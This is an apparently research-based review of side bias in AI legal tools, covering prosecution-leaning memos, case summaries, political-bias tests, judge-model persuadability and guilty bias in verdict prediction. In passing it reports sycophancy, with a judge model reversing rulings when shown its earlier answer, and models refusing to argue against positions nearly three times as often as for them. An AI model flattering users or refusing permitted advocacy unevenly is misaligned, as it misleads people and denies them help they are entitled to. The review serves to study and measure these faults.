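The researchers obtained police reports from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City and picked 20 at random. Every report described an arrest for shoplifting, drug possession or possession with intent to sell. They then made a second version of each report with a planted legal flaw. In eight reports the flaw was minor, such as a small inconsistency. In four it was moderate, such as evidence that a court might exclude. In the other eight it was severe enough to undermine the whole case, for example because the police had the wrong person.

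They submitted each version under about 30 names, half typical of Black men and half of White men, and also stated the suspect's race. They wrote a short and a detailed prompt for each role and repeated every request 30 times. The model returned a memo and a score out of 100 for each request. A score above 50 pointed to prosecution, and a lower score pointed to dismissal or to *diversion*, in which the suspect enters a program such as drug treatment instead of facing ordinary prosecution.

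Mean scores were above 50 in both roles for nearly every report, and fell below 50 only when a planted flaw was severe. With the detailed prompt and no planted flaw, the prosecutor's memos scored 6.6 points higher than the defense attorney's. A minor or moderate flaw lowered the defense score by 4 to 6 points, while a severe flaw lowered it by 35. Scores were about half a point higher for White suspects than for Black suspects, but the difference was not statistically significant.

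A student caught at school with a marijuana vape got a mean score of 68.5, and a person accused of shoplifting $13 of goods got 70.9, although many American prosecutors now drop or divert such cases. In another report, the police stopped someone who was only handing out flyers on a public sidewalk, searched them, and found one to two grams of crack cocaine. A court would probably exclude the drugs from evidence, but the model recommended prosecution and cited the seriousness of the offense.

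The coefficients in the study's regression also show how the user's role, the length of the prompt and a severe flaw interact. Adding them up gives these differences, in points out of 100:

| Difference in mean score | Detailed prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor minus defense, original report | +6.6 | +3.3 |
| Prosecutor minus defense, severe flaw | +10.1 | −9.3 |
| Effect of a severe flaw on the prosecutor's score | −31.7 | −27.7 |
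| Effect of a severe flaw on the defense score | −35.2 | −15.0 |

With the short prompt, a severe flaw lowered the defense attorney's score about half as much as the prosecutor's. A defense attorney who typed a quick request about a severely flawed case would therefore have received a more prosecution-leaning score than the prosecutor. This is worrying for public defenders, who have little time to refine their prompts.

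Short prompts also produced higher scores overall, by about 11 points for the defense when there was no flaw. Any of several differences between the prompts could explain this. The short prompts asked for a score out of 10, while the detailed ones asked for a score out of 100 and explained what 50 meant. The detailed prompt for prosecutors also told the model to consider diversion and limited resources.

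### What the defense scores measured

With the prosecutor prompts, the model had to recommend what the prosecutor's office should do, while with the defense prompts, printed in an appendix to the study, it had to tell the defense what to expect the prosecutor to do. A defense score of 75 therefore means the model expected charges, not that its memo argued badly for the client.

Pulvino and colleagues chose this wording to make the scores easier to compare, but it means the experiment is not a mirrored test. The model gave a recommendation in the prosecutor role and a forecast in the defense role. If prosecutors in Seattle usually file charges after arrests like these, a high score is an accurate forecast for a defense attorney. The finding that scores favored prosecution "even from a defense perspective" is therefore weaker evidence of side bias than it first appears.

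A better measure would be how well each memo helps its side. The detailed defense prompt asked for the strengths and weaknesses of the client's case, so the memos could be assessed this way. At least some of them served the client poorly. One memo about a shoplifting case listed leaving without paying as a weakness for the defense, although the police report mentioned the defendants paying for the items. The study does not count how often such mistakes hurt each side.

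Defense memos mentioned rehabilitation and legal problems more often, and prosecutors' memos mentioned public safety more often. Once the regression controlled for these themes, the user's role made no significant difference to the score. The role may therefore have affected the scores mainly by changing which subjects came up.

The theme counts are crude, however. To find memos that mentioned a legal problem, the researchers searched for ten terms, including "misidentified", "unconstitutional", "accused" and "weak". This method would miss a memo that said a search violated the Fourth Amendment but used none of the ten terms, and it would count one that merely called the suspect "the accused". That affects one of the study's more alarming figures, that the model still recommended prosecution in 36% of the memos that noted a legal issue.

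The study also reports no comparison with lawyers' scores. Police reports give the officers' account, and all of these incidents ended in an arrest, so the evidence in the original versions may have favored prosecution. Without knowing how experienced prosecutors would score the same 20 reports, we can't tell how much of a score of 75 comes from the merits of the case and how much from the model.

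The planted flaws partly make up for this. Each flawed report differs from its original only in the flaw, and everyone can agree which way the score should move. The score moved the right way, but often too little, which is good evidence that this model gave legal defects too little weight. Since such defects nearly always help the defense, underweighting them would favor prosecutors in practice.

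It is less clear how far the result extends. Only four reports had moderate flaws and eight had severe ones. The regression has 4,784 observations, but they all come from the same 20 reports, so its standard errors probably understate how much the results would vary with other reports.

The researchers also used an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations behind the models that lawyers use now. They expect newer models to reason better about law but to have leanings of their own. They suggest that a model that detects cues GPT-3.5 missed might show less of the prosecution default and more racial bias. A limited search found no repeat of the experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the prosecution default in current tools is unknown.

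*The biased co-counsel* (Voutyrakou and Voutyrakos, 2026) tested a newer model, ChatGPT-5, as a defense attorney in a sexual assault case under Greek law. The 90 runs differed only in whether the accuser was a woman, a man or a transgender woman. The model built the defense around a different motive for each: emotional vulnerability in a relationship for women, calculated opportunism for men, and an ideological agenda for transgender women. It also often relied on outdated ideas about how victims behave instead of the current law on consent. A defendant whose attorney used such a draft could lose credibility in court. But the experiment didn't have the model write for the accuser or the prosecution, so it can't show whether they would have received better help.

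### Why a model might favor prosecution

Pulvino and colleagues mainly blame the models' training text. Police reports, press releases and the news stories that draw on them describe crimes from the authorities' point of view. Charging documents state as fact that the defendant broke the law. Defense attorneys usually avoid drawing attention to their clients and publish far less. More than 90% of convictions come from guilty pleas, so the prosecutor's account often stands without a trial. Cases that prosecutors drop or divert leave few documents. A model trained on this record could learn that prosecution follows arrest more often than it does.

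The researchers also consider sycophancy, which would lead a model to give high scores to prosecutors and low ones to defense attorneys. Because the user's role had only a modest effect, they conclude that the training text or the developer's later choices outweighed any sycophancy. This conclusion depends on the defense prompts, in which defense attorneys asked the model to predict what the prosecutor would do and so expressed no opinion for it to agree with.

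The study provides no direct experimental support for any of these explanations. A developer could test the main one by training copies of a model on different mixtures of prosecution and defense documents and running the same police reports through each. If the explanation is right, copies trained on more defense documents should score the reports lower.

There is some evidence from politics that training on slanted text can make a model less even-handed. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, trained a small Llama model further on articles with a progressive or conservative slant. The model treated opposing political requests even-handedly in 82.0% of pairs before this training and 49.8% afterwards. Because the articles included both slants, the result does not show that a surplus of text from one side makes a model favor that side.

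The same experiment suggests a possible remedy. When the researchers labeled each article with its slant during training and then asked for unbiased writing, the rate was 64.8%, so the labels recovered only about half of the loss. The developer of a legal model could similarly label each brief with the party that filed it, but it is not known whether this would reduce side bias.

### Summaries for opposing attorneys

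The Swiss experiment by Cho and colleagues is closer to everyday legal work, because lawyers often ask AI tools to summarize decisions. A score of 0.04 on the favorability index from the previous section means a summary included 4 percentage points more of a party's favorable facts than of its unfavorable ones. They also computed the index for the court's legal reasoning.

Two grading models labeled the facts and checked the summaries. These are the results for criminal cases, where positive numbers favor the defense:

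| Summary written for | Facts, GPT-4o | Facts, DeepSeek | Reasoning, GPT-4o | Reasoning, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 0.047 | 0.048 | −0.044 | −0.061 |
| Judge | 0.026 | 0.030 | −0.071 | −0.097 |
| Prosecutor | 0.001 | 0.019 | −0.093 | −0.105 |
| Defense attorney | 0.012 | 0.041 | −0.025 | −0.036 |
| Readers of a Swiss law blog (written by experts) | 0.012 | 0.041 | −0.037 | −0.062 |

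The differences in facts were tiny. Summaries for defense attorneys favored the defense 1 to 2 points more than summaries for prosecutors did, and no more than the experts' summaries for a law blog did. Summaries written for no particular reader favored the defense most. The index also varied a lot between combinations of models, with standard deviations of 0.013 to 0.082, so the order of the roles could easily change.

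The role affected the legal reasoning in the summaries more than the facts. Every type of summary included more reasoning that hurt the defense than helped it, which may be because the prosecution had won most of the cases. But this imbalance was about 7 points smaller in defense attorneys' summaries than in prosecutors'. An evaluator who counted only facts would have missed most of the role's effect.

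Attorneys' summaries also left out more facts than judges' summaries did. The grading models found this for defense attorneys and respondents' attorneys, and human raters found it for plaintiffs' attorneys too. In criminal cases, o1 wrote much longer summaries for defense attorneys than for judges, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions there. The instructions are a more likely cause. Under them, judges' summaries had to cover the facts, while attorneys' summaries had to start with the arguments for their client and add the facts that supported them.

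The difference was much bigger in human ratings than in the index. In five criminal cases, the study's three annotators judged all of o1's summaries for defense attorneys to be favorable to the defense, compared with less than 20% of its summaries for prosecutors. The index records only whether a fact appears, not where it appears, how much emphasis it gets, or whether the next sentence explains it away. Since o1 was instructed to rebut counterarguments in the defense summaries, much of the slant probably lies in what the index leaves out. A test for side bias that relied on counting facts could rate two briefs as equal even when lawyers would prefer one of them.

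The private-law summaries come closer to a mirrored test, because attorneys for plaintiffs and respondents had the same instructions. The researchers scored both sides' summaries from the plaintiff's standpoint. If we assume that whatever helps the plaintiff hurts the respondent, we can reverse the sign of the respondents' scores to measure how much their summaries help their own client. On this basis, plaintiffs got the more helpful summaries when GPT-4o was the grader (0.022 versus −0.006 for respondents), but respondents did when the DeepSeek model was the grader (0.044 versus −0.019 for plaintiffs).

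These scores also include any imbalance in the judgments themselves. Subtracting the score of the experts' blog summaries removes some of that imbalance, much as lawyer-written briefs would in a mirrored test. After this subtraction, both graders' scores show a shift of 2 to 3 points in the client's favor in summaries written for a plaintiff's attorney, and almost no shift in those written for a respondent's attorney. But if we instead subtract the score of the summaries written for no particular reader, the two graders' results conflict again. Effects that are this small and depend this much on the baseline do not establish bias toward either side.

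### Paired prompts about politics

AI companies have worked more on political bias than on bias between litigants, but parts of their methods can be reused to test legal tools. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing political positions. For example, one prompt might ask for an essay supporting the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other for an essay supporting the Republicans'.

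A grading model then rates the two responses on three measures. The first, *even-handedness*, is whether both responses are equally helpful, with similar depth and evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly. The second is how often responses acknowledge opposing views, and the third is how often the model refuses. These measures correspond fairly well to the differences in quality, candor and willingness that matter in legal work.

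With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, four of the six models tested, including Sonnet 4.5 itself, scored between 94% and 97% for even-handedness. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. The models are now more than a year old, and Anthropic cautions that they ran with different settings and that a model's standing instructions can noticeably change its even-handedness. A legal tool may therefore score differently from the language model inside it, so it should be tested as its customers use it.

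An overall rate of 94% does not show whether the other 6% of pairs favored one side or split evenly between the two. An evaluator measuring side bias should therefore report the failures on each side separately.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages, and graded 12,318 pairs with a procedure adapted from Anthropic's. The "for" side supported, for example, environmental or gender policies. The grader judged 14.5% of the pairs uneven. The uneven pairs favored the "for" side 11.5 times as often as the "against" side, and the direction was the same in all 11 models. The models also hedged more when they wrote against a position, and refused to write against one nearly three times as often as they refused to write for one.

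Only 60% to 75% of pairs on gender, immigration and climate change were even-handed, compared with more than 82% on every other topic. A legal research tool might likewise be fair in contract disputes and unfair in evictions, and an average over all areas of law would hide the problem.

The study also measured where a model's neutral writing fell between its own arguments for and against each position. Differences between passages on the same topic, by the same model and in the same language, accounted for 88% of the variation. These differences mostly reflected the wording of the prompt, so a test that used one fixed wording for the tenant and one for the landlord might measure the effect of those two sentences. Writing many versions of the request and using each for both parties would be safer. Language explained more of the remaining variation than the choice of model did, so a tool for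 Swiss or Canadian lawyers would need testing in each language they use.

Other parts of the method for testing political bias don't suit legal research tools. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* excludes web search because finding and selecting sources involves separate systems. A legal research tool has to find sources, so a test without that step could miss the cause of a bias. Anthropic's test uses single short requests, but a lawyer may use a tool through many rounds of research and drafting.

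The biggest difference is that a political test doesn't have to account for the merits of each side's position. Its designers want equally good essays for both parties and don't have to decide whose healthcare policy is better, so they don't need the lawyer-written briefs or lists of authorities that a legal test requires.

### Disagreement among graders

When a model grades even-handedness, the result may depend on the choice of model. Anthropic tested this by having different graders assess the same pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92% of the time and with another Claude model 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The agreement between models suggests that their grades are consistent, but models with similar training could share a mistake.

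The graders' disagreements followed a pattern. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response sounded helpful but didn't do what the user asked, for instance because it only said that the issue was complex. It also passed some pairs in which one side had clearly better arguments and evidence. The gap between the graders was largest for Llama 4, the model with the lowest score.

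Amayuelas and colleagues found larger differences between graders. They had three models grade about 2,400 of their pairs, and the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% with Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 97.2% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Gemini therefore rated five times as many pairs uneven as GPT did. The third grader, Cohere's Command A, rated its own writing 12.9 points more even-handed than the other two did. It also appeared to apply the scale for refusals backwards.

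The researchers then examined 12 of the pairs on which Gemini and GPT disagreed, and sided with Gemini in 11. In some of these pairs, a response listed the arguments the user had asked for and then rebutted each one. GPT accepted these pairs because both responses contained plenty of text. A grader with this weakness would be unsuitable for legal briefs, because it would pass a tenant's brief that set out the tenant's arguments and then explained why the landlord should win.

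All three graders did agree on which topics had the largest gaps and which side the gaps favored. This suggests that the direction of a bias is easier to establish than its size. But no human graded these pairs independently, so all three graders could share the same error, and in the Swiss summaries even the direction depended on the grader.

Evaluators of legal tools should not use the model that wrote the briefs as the grader. At least two graders from different developers should score the same pairs, and lawyers should read a sample of the pairs on which the graders disagree. A vendor's claim that its tool is 95% even-handed means little unless the vendor names the grader, because the choice of grader alone could change the figure by ten points.

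### Approval from both sides

Another approach is to have people who disagree with each other rate the responses. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on political issues and had them rate AI responses without telling them which model wrote each one. The study covered 20 issues and 1,600 responses.

The researchers define a neutral response in two steps. They first discard any response if another one would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. From the rest, they choose the one that the two sides approve of most equally. Without the first step, a useless answer that both sides dislike equally would count as neutral.

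Responses with one paragraph for each side did best on 60% of the issues. Their average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. Without instructions about sides, four of the five models got higher approval from liberals. GPT 5.4 had the largest gap, with 0.72 from liberals and 0.60 from conservatives.

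GPT 5.4 also wrote responses from each side's perspective, which are the study's closest equivalent to opposing briefs. Conservatives rated the conservative responses 0.74, and liberals rated the liberal responses 0.75. The model satisfied both sides about equally when it wrote for them, although its default responses clearly pleased one side more. If legal tools behave similarly, a tool could lean toward landlords when a mediator asks a neutral question, yet write equally good briefs for landlords and tenants. A tool could also answer neutral questions evenly but write better briefs for one side. An evaluator therefore has to test neutral questions and requests for advocacy separately.

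The prosecution study also did not prompt GPT-3.5 to argue in either role, so it provides little evidence about whether the model could have written as good a motion for the defense as for the prosecution.

In law, balanced approval would suit neutral documents, such as a case summary for a mediator. Prosecutors and public defenders could rate the same summary, and a large gap in their approval would be a reason to look for omissions. Balanced approval is a poor test of whether the summary states the law correctly. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose issues that depend on values, where neither side is simply mistaken. But a landlord who missed a clear statutory deadline may dislike an accurate summary, and rewriting it until the landlord approves would make it worse.

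Some people objected to hearing the other side of a political question at all. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced responses than for those that took their side. Parties to a legal dispute, with money or liberty at stake, may react at least as strongly, so lawyers with no client in the dispute would be better raters than the parties.

### Civil disputes

A limited search found no experiment that had a model draft for both the plaintiff and the defendant in a civil dispute and compared the quality of the drafts. The Swiss private-law summaries are the nearest equivalent, but they summarize finished judgments instead of arguing an open case. We can therefore only infer whether AI tools write better for employers or employees, or for landlords or tenants.

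*BriefMe* (2025), a related collection of tasks based on real legal briefs, tests whether models can condense an argument into a heading, supply a missing argument, and find a missing case citation. The tasks do not compare the parties. Researchers could sort the results by which party filed each brief, but a difference might only mean that one side's lawyers tend to cite better-known cases. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) concerns a civil dispute over shared parenting under Czech family law, but a preference for mothers or fathers is different from a preference for whoever brings the case.

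Suttle and Lillis already have some of the necessary material, since their advocate models wrote arguments for both sides of 15 appellate cases. A judge model could compare the two arguments each advocate wrote for a case. Suttle and Lillis also checked whether their judge models systematically prefer particular parties, which an evaluator would need to know before attributing a gap between the arguments to the advocate. The cases are too few to measure side bias but enough to try out the procedure.

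The prosecution default is a weak guide to what such an experiment would find, because the explanations for it rest on police reports, charging documents and guilty pleas, which have no close counterpart in civil law. Published material could favor either side. Law firms that represent employers publish a lot of advice for them, which might help a model argue for employers, but news reports about a lawsuit often begin with the plaintiff's complaint, which might help it argue for employees. Both are guesses, and the balance could differ between employment, housing and contract law.

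## Experiments in which a model decides between the sides

Some people already use judge models to decide disputes or predict the result, so a model that leans toward landlords could cost a tenant the deposit. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) describes an arbitration service, launched by the American Arbitration Association in 2026, in which the AI takes the lead and a human reviews its output. Researchers also use judge models to score the briefs that advocate models write, and a fault in the judge model can then be mistaken for a fault in the tool being tested.

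A model that decides the deposit dispute should reach the same result whether or not the landlord could afford a better advocate, but a model that scores two briefs has to give the better one a higher score. A judge model that responds strongly to good advocacy may therefore be bad at deciding disputes but useful for scoring briefs.

### How to measure persuadability

The most detailed evidence comes from Suttle and Lillis's experiment on 15 split appellate decisions. Four models acted as advocates (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5), and each wrote ten arguments of up to 300 words for each side of each case. The model saw only the facts and the legal question for five of the ten arguments, and also saw a summary of the arguments from the real case for the other five.

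All 20 judge configurations read the same pairs of opposing arguments. For any two advocates, the researchers define a judge's *pairwise persuadability* as:

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials each advocate won, and n is the number of trials between them. If GPT-5.1 beats GPT-4o in 75 of 100 trials, the score is |75 − 25| / 200 = 0.25. GPT-5.1 won 25 percentage points more often than the 50% we would expect if the choice of advocate made no difference. The score runs from 0 to 0.5.

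The researchers also average the score over all six pairs of advocates. This average would be above zero by chance alone, because the formula ignores which advocate did better. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge unaffected by the choice of advocate would still score about 0.04. The lowest average in the experiment was 0.08, and the researchers found a statistically significant effect for every judge.

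### How often the stronger advocate won

The stronger advocate in a pair typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, won between 63% and just over 90% of the time against the weakest, GPT-4o.

A gap like this can favor one kind of party even if the judge has no leaning. If landlords paid for the strongest advocate and tenants used the weakest, landlords would win at least 63% of otherwise evenly balanced disputes, and over 90% with the most persuadable judge. Suttle raises this as a problem of access to justice, but points out that nobody knows whether human judges are more or less persuadable in similar cases. Good lawyers presumably win more often before human judges too.

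Suttle and Lillis checked whether each judge preferred one party in each case, and found a significant preference in 40% to 93% of the cases, depending on the judge and on what the advocates had seen. They sorted these preferences by who had won in the real court and did not break down their results by type of party, so the figures don't show whether any judge favored governments, companies or individuals.

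The code and data are public, so someone else could label the parties and compare win rates by side. For example, GPT-5.1 might beat GPT-4o 80% of the time when arguing for companies but only 65% of the time when arguing for individuals. This would show that the newer model has a larger advantage when arguing for companies, but not which of the two models is biased. Fifteen cases are also too few for a firm answer.

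### Firm judgment or guessing

A judge model might score low on persuadability because it reads the deposit statute, forms a view and keeps to it no matter who argues, or because it can't follow the arguments and picks a winner more or less at random. In both cases each advocate would win about half the time.

To tell these apart, Suttle and Lillis ran one-sided trials. They first asked each judge to decide a case from only the facts and the legal question. They then gave it the same case with a single argument, written by GPT-5.1 for the party it had ruled against. A judge with a firm view should usually keep its ruling, while one that cannot evaluate arguments may side with the only argument it sees.

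These are the results for five of the judges. The persuadability scores are averages over all pairs of advocates, from the trials in which the advocates had not seen the real arguments.

| Judge model | Persuadability | Result changed when the order was reversed | Result changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 0.103 | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.108 | 17% | 17% |
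| Magistral Small | 0.109 | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.089 | 58% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.185 | 16% | 76% |

The first four judges have similar persuadability scores, but only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 mostly kept to their own view. GPT-5 nano had the lowest score of any judge in the experiment, yet most one-sided arguments swayed it. It also changed its answer in 58% of trials when the parties swapped places, compared with the 50% expected from a coin flip.

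The advocate had a large effect on DeepSeek-chat's decisions, but the order had a fairly small one, so the model seems to have based its decisions on differences between the arguments. The advocate's influence would be worrying in an arbitrator. But DeepSeek-chat would be much better than GPT-5 nano for comparing a tool's briefs for landlords and tenants, because GPT-5 nano might miss a real gap between them.

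Suttle and Lillis did not assess the quality of the decisions, so their results don't show whether a judge that kept to its view was right. The results of the one-sided trials also depended on the format of the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11% of its decisions when the prompt left out its earlier answer and 55% when the prompt included it. The researchers attribute this increase to sycophancy, which they think matters much less when a judge hears from both parties.

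### What makes an argument persuasive to a model

A win rate is a reasonable measure of how well a tool serves each party if judge models reward legal substance, but if they reward style, a tool could look biased merely because its briefs for one side read better. Suttle and Lillis found some evidence that judge models reward substance. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself, and showed only one copy the real arguments. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, but its win rates ranged only from 51% to 68%.

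The researchers also asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same party would be more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, compared with about 90 expected from guessing. Both preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall, as the judge models did. The judge models consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked them last. The judge models may therefore respond to qualities that lawyers don't care about.

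Judge models differ in how often they favor the advocate who makes more arguments. That advocate won 43% of the time when the judge was Gemini 3 Pro on its smaller thinking budget, and 59% of the time when it was the thinking version of Qwen3-8B. If a research tool gives landlords five arguments and tenants three, the same briefs might make the tool appear to favor landlords with Qwen as the judge and tenants with Gemini.

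Arguments that relied mainly on the purpose of a law also did worse than those that relied mainly on its text. The researchers warn that weak cases could explain the difference, since advocates may turn to purpose when they have nothing better. But if judge models do undervalue arguments from purpose, this would hurt any kind of party that depends on such arguments. This might include tenants, if they often cite the protective purpose of a housing statute.

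### The order of parties and evidence

Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and found that some model judges favored whichever party came in a particular position. Of the 20 configurations in the study's table, two significantly favored the party that came first and five the party that came second. Because the direction varied, an evaluator can't correct for this bias by assuming that all models prefer the first argument.

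Some of the changed results were probably due to the models' ordinary inconsistency between runs. With no arguments to read, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer in 97% of runs, so two runs of the same prompt would disagree at most 6% of the time. Reversing the order of the arguments changed its answer in 18% of trials, which suggests a real effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer in 92% of runs, so two runs could disagree up to 15% of the time. Reversing the order changed its answer in 11% of trials, which is no evidence of an order effect. A more direct check would be to rerun the prompts with the arguments in the same order and count how many answers change.

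The order of the evidence can matter too. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence. The models read the passages in either order and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. In half of the trials, they also gave an interim rating after the first passage. The paper compares their ratings with those of 120 people in an earlier experiment, including judges, prosecutors, defense attorneys and people without legal training.

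| Who rated, and how | Mean guilt rating, innocence passage last | Mean guilt rating, guilt passage last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, final rating only | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, with interim rating | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, final rating only | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, with interim rating | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People, final rating only | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, with interim rating | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

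GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and the human participants all gave more weight to whatever came last, though the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2. If a prosecutor's office always put the suspect's explanation before the police evidence, this effect would help the prosecution in every file.

Giving an interim rating also raised GPT-4o's final guilt rating, by 0.70 points when the innocence passage came last and by 1.27 points when the guilt passage came last. A tool built on that model could therefore favor the prosecution just because it assessed the case in stages, and balancing the order of the evidence would not remove this bias. In people, an interim rating instead strengthened the effect of whichever passage came last.

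Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced the order effect by about 0.3 points but did not eliminate it. Telling it to act as a legal expert made no reliable difference. Each model and prompt had 720 trials, but they all used the same six cases, so the size of the effect could be quite different in other cases.

### Guilty bias in predicted verdicts

Models that predict verdicts can favor the prosecution, as models that write memos do by default. *Guilty bias* is a tendency to find defendants guilty when they should be acquitted. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, attribute it to training data in which the descriptions of facts usually follow the prosecution's account and nearly all of the cases end in conviction.

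Their remedy is to make the model argue for the defense before it makes a final decision. The system asks whether the defendant's act meets the definition of the crime, whether something such as self-defense justifies it, and whether the defendant is personally responsible. At each step, the model gives a provisional answer, a second copy of the model acting as a defense lawyer argues against that answer, and the first copy decides again. The system acquits as soon as one step goes in the defendant's favor.

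Jeong and Lee tested how much the lawyer contributes by removing it and keeping everything else the same. They used Qwen 2.5, a small open-weight model, on a set of Chinese criminal cases. The *false guilty rate* is the share of innocent defendants whom the system finds guilty, and the *false not-guilty rate* is the share of guilty defendants whom it acquits.

| Version of the system | False guilty rate | False not-guilty rate |
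|---|---|---|
| With the defense lawyer | 23.2% | 21.6% |
| Without the lawyer | 38.8% | 2.0% |
| With a neutral critic instead of the lawyer | 56.4% | 2.0% |

Without the lawyer, nearly all the errors hurt defendants. The lawyer made the two error rates almost equal, but it did not make the system more accurate. If the set contained equal numbers of innocent and guilty defendants, the overall error rate would be 22.4% with the lawyer and 20.4% without. Jeong and Lee therefore describe the lawyer as a counterweight, not as an aid to reasoning. Criminal law treats a false conviction as much worse than a false acquittal, which is a good reason to accept a slightly higher overall error rate in exchange for fewer false convictions. It is also a reason to want the false conviction rate to be lower than the false acquittal rate, not just equal to it.

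The neutral critic did worse than no critic, so a second opinion may not help a defendant unless the model is told to look for a defense. But when the researchers added the lawyer to a model already trained to recognize innocence, the combination acquitted 99.6% of guilty defendants.

Earlier researchers had created the innocent defendants in the Chinese cases by rewriting the facts of convictions, so Jeong and Lee also collected 3,412 real judgments from South Korea, including acquittals. On these, compared with a simpler version that had no lawyer, the full system reduced Qwen's false guilty rate from 84.5% to 16.7% but raised its false not-guilty rate from 10.0% to 31.3%.

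Results with commercial models were weaker. On the South Korean cases, the system reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's false guilty rate from 76.8% to 62.0%, and GPT-4.1 mini's only from 59.7% to 58.5%. Some of these errors may come from the text the models received. If a description repeats the prosecution's account and leaves out the evidence that led to the acquittal, a model may be right that the account describes a crime. Giving experienced defense lawyers the same descriptions would show how many of the acquittals a person could predict from them.

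### Simulated jurors and defendants who speak

Some lawyers have started to rehearse trials before simulated jurors. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* uses 500 invented criminal cases to test how such jurors respond to a statement from the defendant. Each case had 12 jurors with different political views and two versions of the defendant. The jurors decided each case with and without a statement of about 15 sentences, in which the defendant appealed for sympathy, justified the act or expressed remorse. A legal expert rated the severity of each possible verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (the gravest crimes).

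On average, the statement made the verdict harsher in 15 of the 20 models. The average changes were small, from 0.55 points more lenient in Gemini 3 Flash to 0.59 points harsher in Qwen3. Most verdicts did not change. With Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the statement made 8% of verdicts more lenient and 14% harsher.

These results don't establish that the models discount what defendants say, because some of the statements contain admissions. In one case, a woman accused of stabbing her partner says she reacted in panic when he came at her with a bottle. A juror who was unsure who held the knife could reasonably move toward manslaughter after hearing this. The experiment also included no matching statement from a victim or prosecutor, so it can't show whether the jurors would have been equally skeptical of an emotional appeal from the other side.

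The jurors' assigned politics had a clearer effect. Conservative jurors gave harsher verdicts than neutral ones, and neutral jurors were harsher than liberal ones. In most models, a statement also helped defendants more when their background suited the juror's politics. A lawyer who asks a model to play a particular juror may want this effect, but a few words in a tool's hidden instructions could also tilt its assessment of a case toward the prosecution or the defense.

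### Precedent, sympathy and irrelevant details

*Judge AI*, by Posner and Saran, offers the best-known evidence that irrelevant facts need not influence a model's decisions. They gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, while precedent did not. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, and the researchers could not make it decide like the judges by changing the prompt.

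*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a 2026 lecture by Posner, states that the pattern held in a later experiment about which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The human judges in that experiment were inconsistent.

A model that follows clear authority should be harder to sway with a moving story or a polished brief, which helps a party with precedent on its side. The model's approach may not be better overall, though. Norton and Rapoport (2025), in *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, quote Posner and Saran's own caution that a judge's willingness to depart from rules can be a strength. GPT-4o also decided much as law students did, apart from its possible bias toward affirming convictions.

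Other irrelevant details do affect models. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's gender or the level of the court. Sixteen models then predicted prison sentences from the resulting 177,100 versions of the facts. At the setting meant to make answers most consistent, changing a detail altered the predicted sentence more than 15% of the time on average. Fourteen of 15 models showed more significant biases than chance would explain.

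Hu and colleagues also found that the models were far too harsh. Their predictions differed from the real sentence by an average of 65 months, and the average percentage error was 219%. A prediction that is too short can't be wrong by more than 100%, so the high average must come largely from predictions that were too long. This harshness resembles guilty bias, but it concerns punishment after a conviction. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not use extended reasoning, so newer ones may be more accurate.

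More accurate models in that study tended to be more biased. The researchers suggest that a model which learns to predict the sentences that real courts impose also learns those courts' biases. A developer who improves a tool's forecasts could therefore make it less fair to some defendants, unless someone tests for both accuracy and bias.

Most of this evidence comes from criminal law. One of the few civil results is from a very small experiment in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026), where models awarded employees more when the employer was a prestigious company.

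### Unstable answers to hard questions

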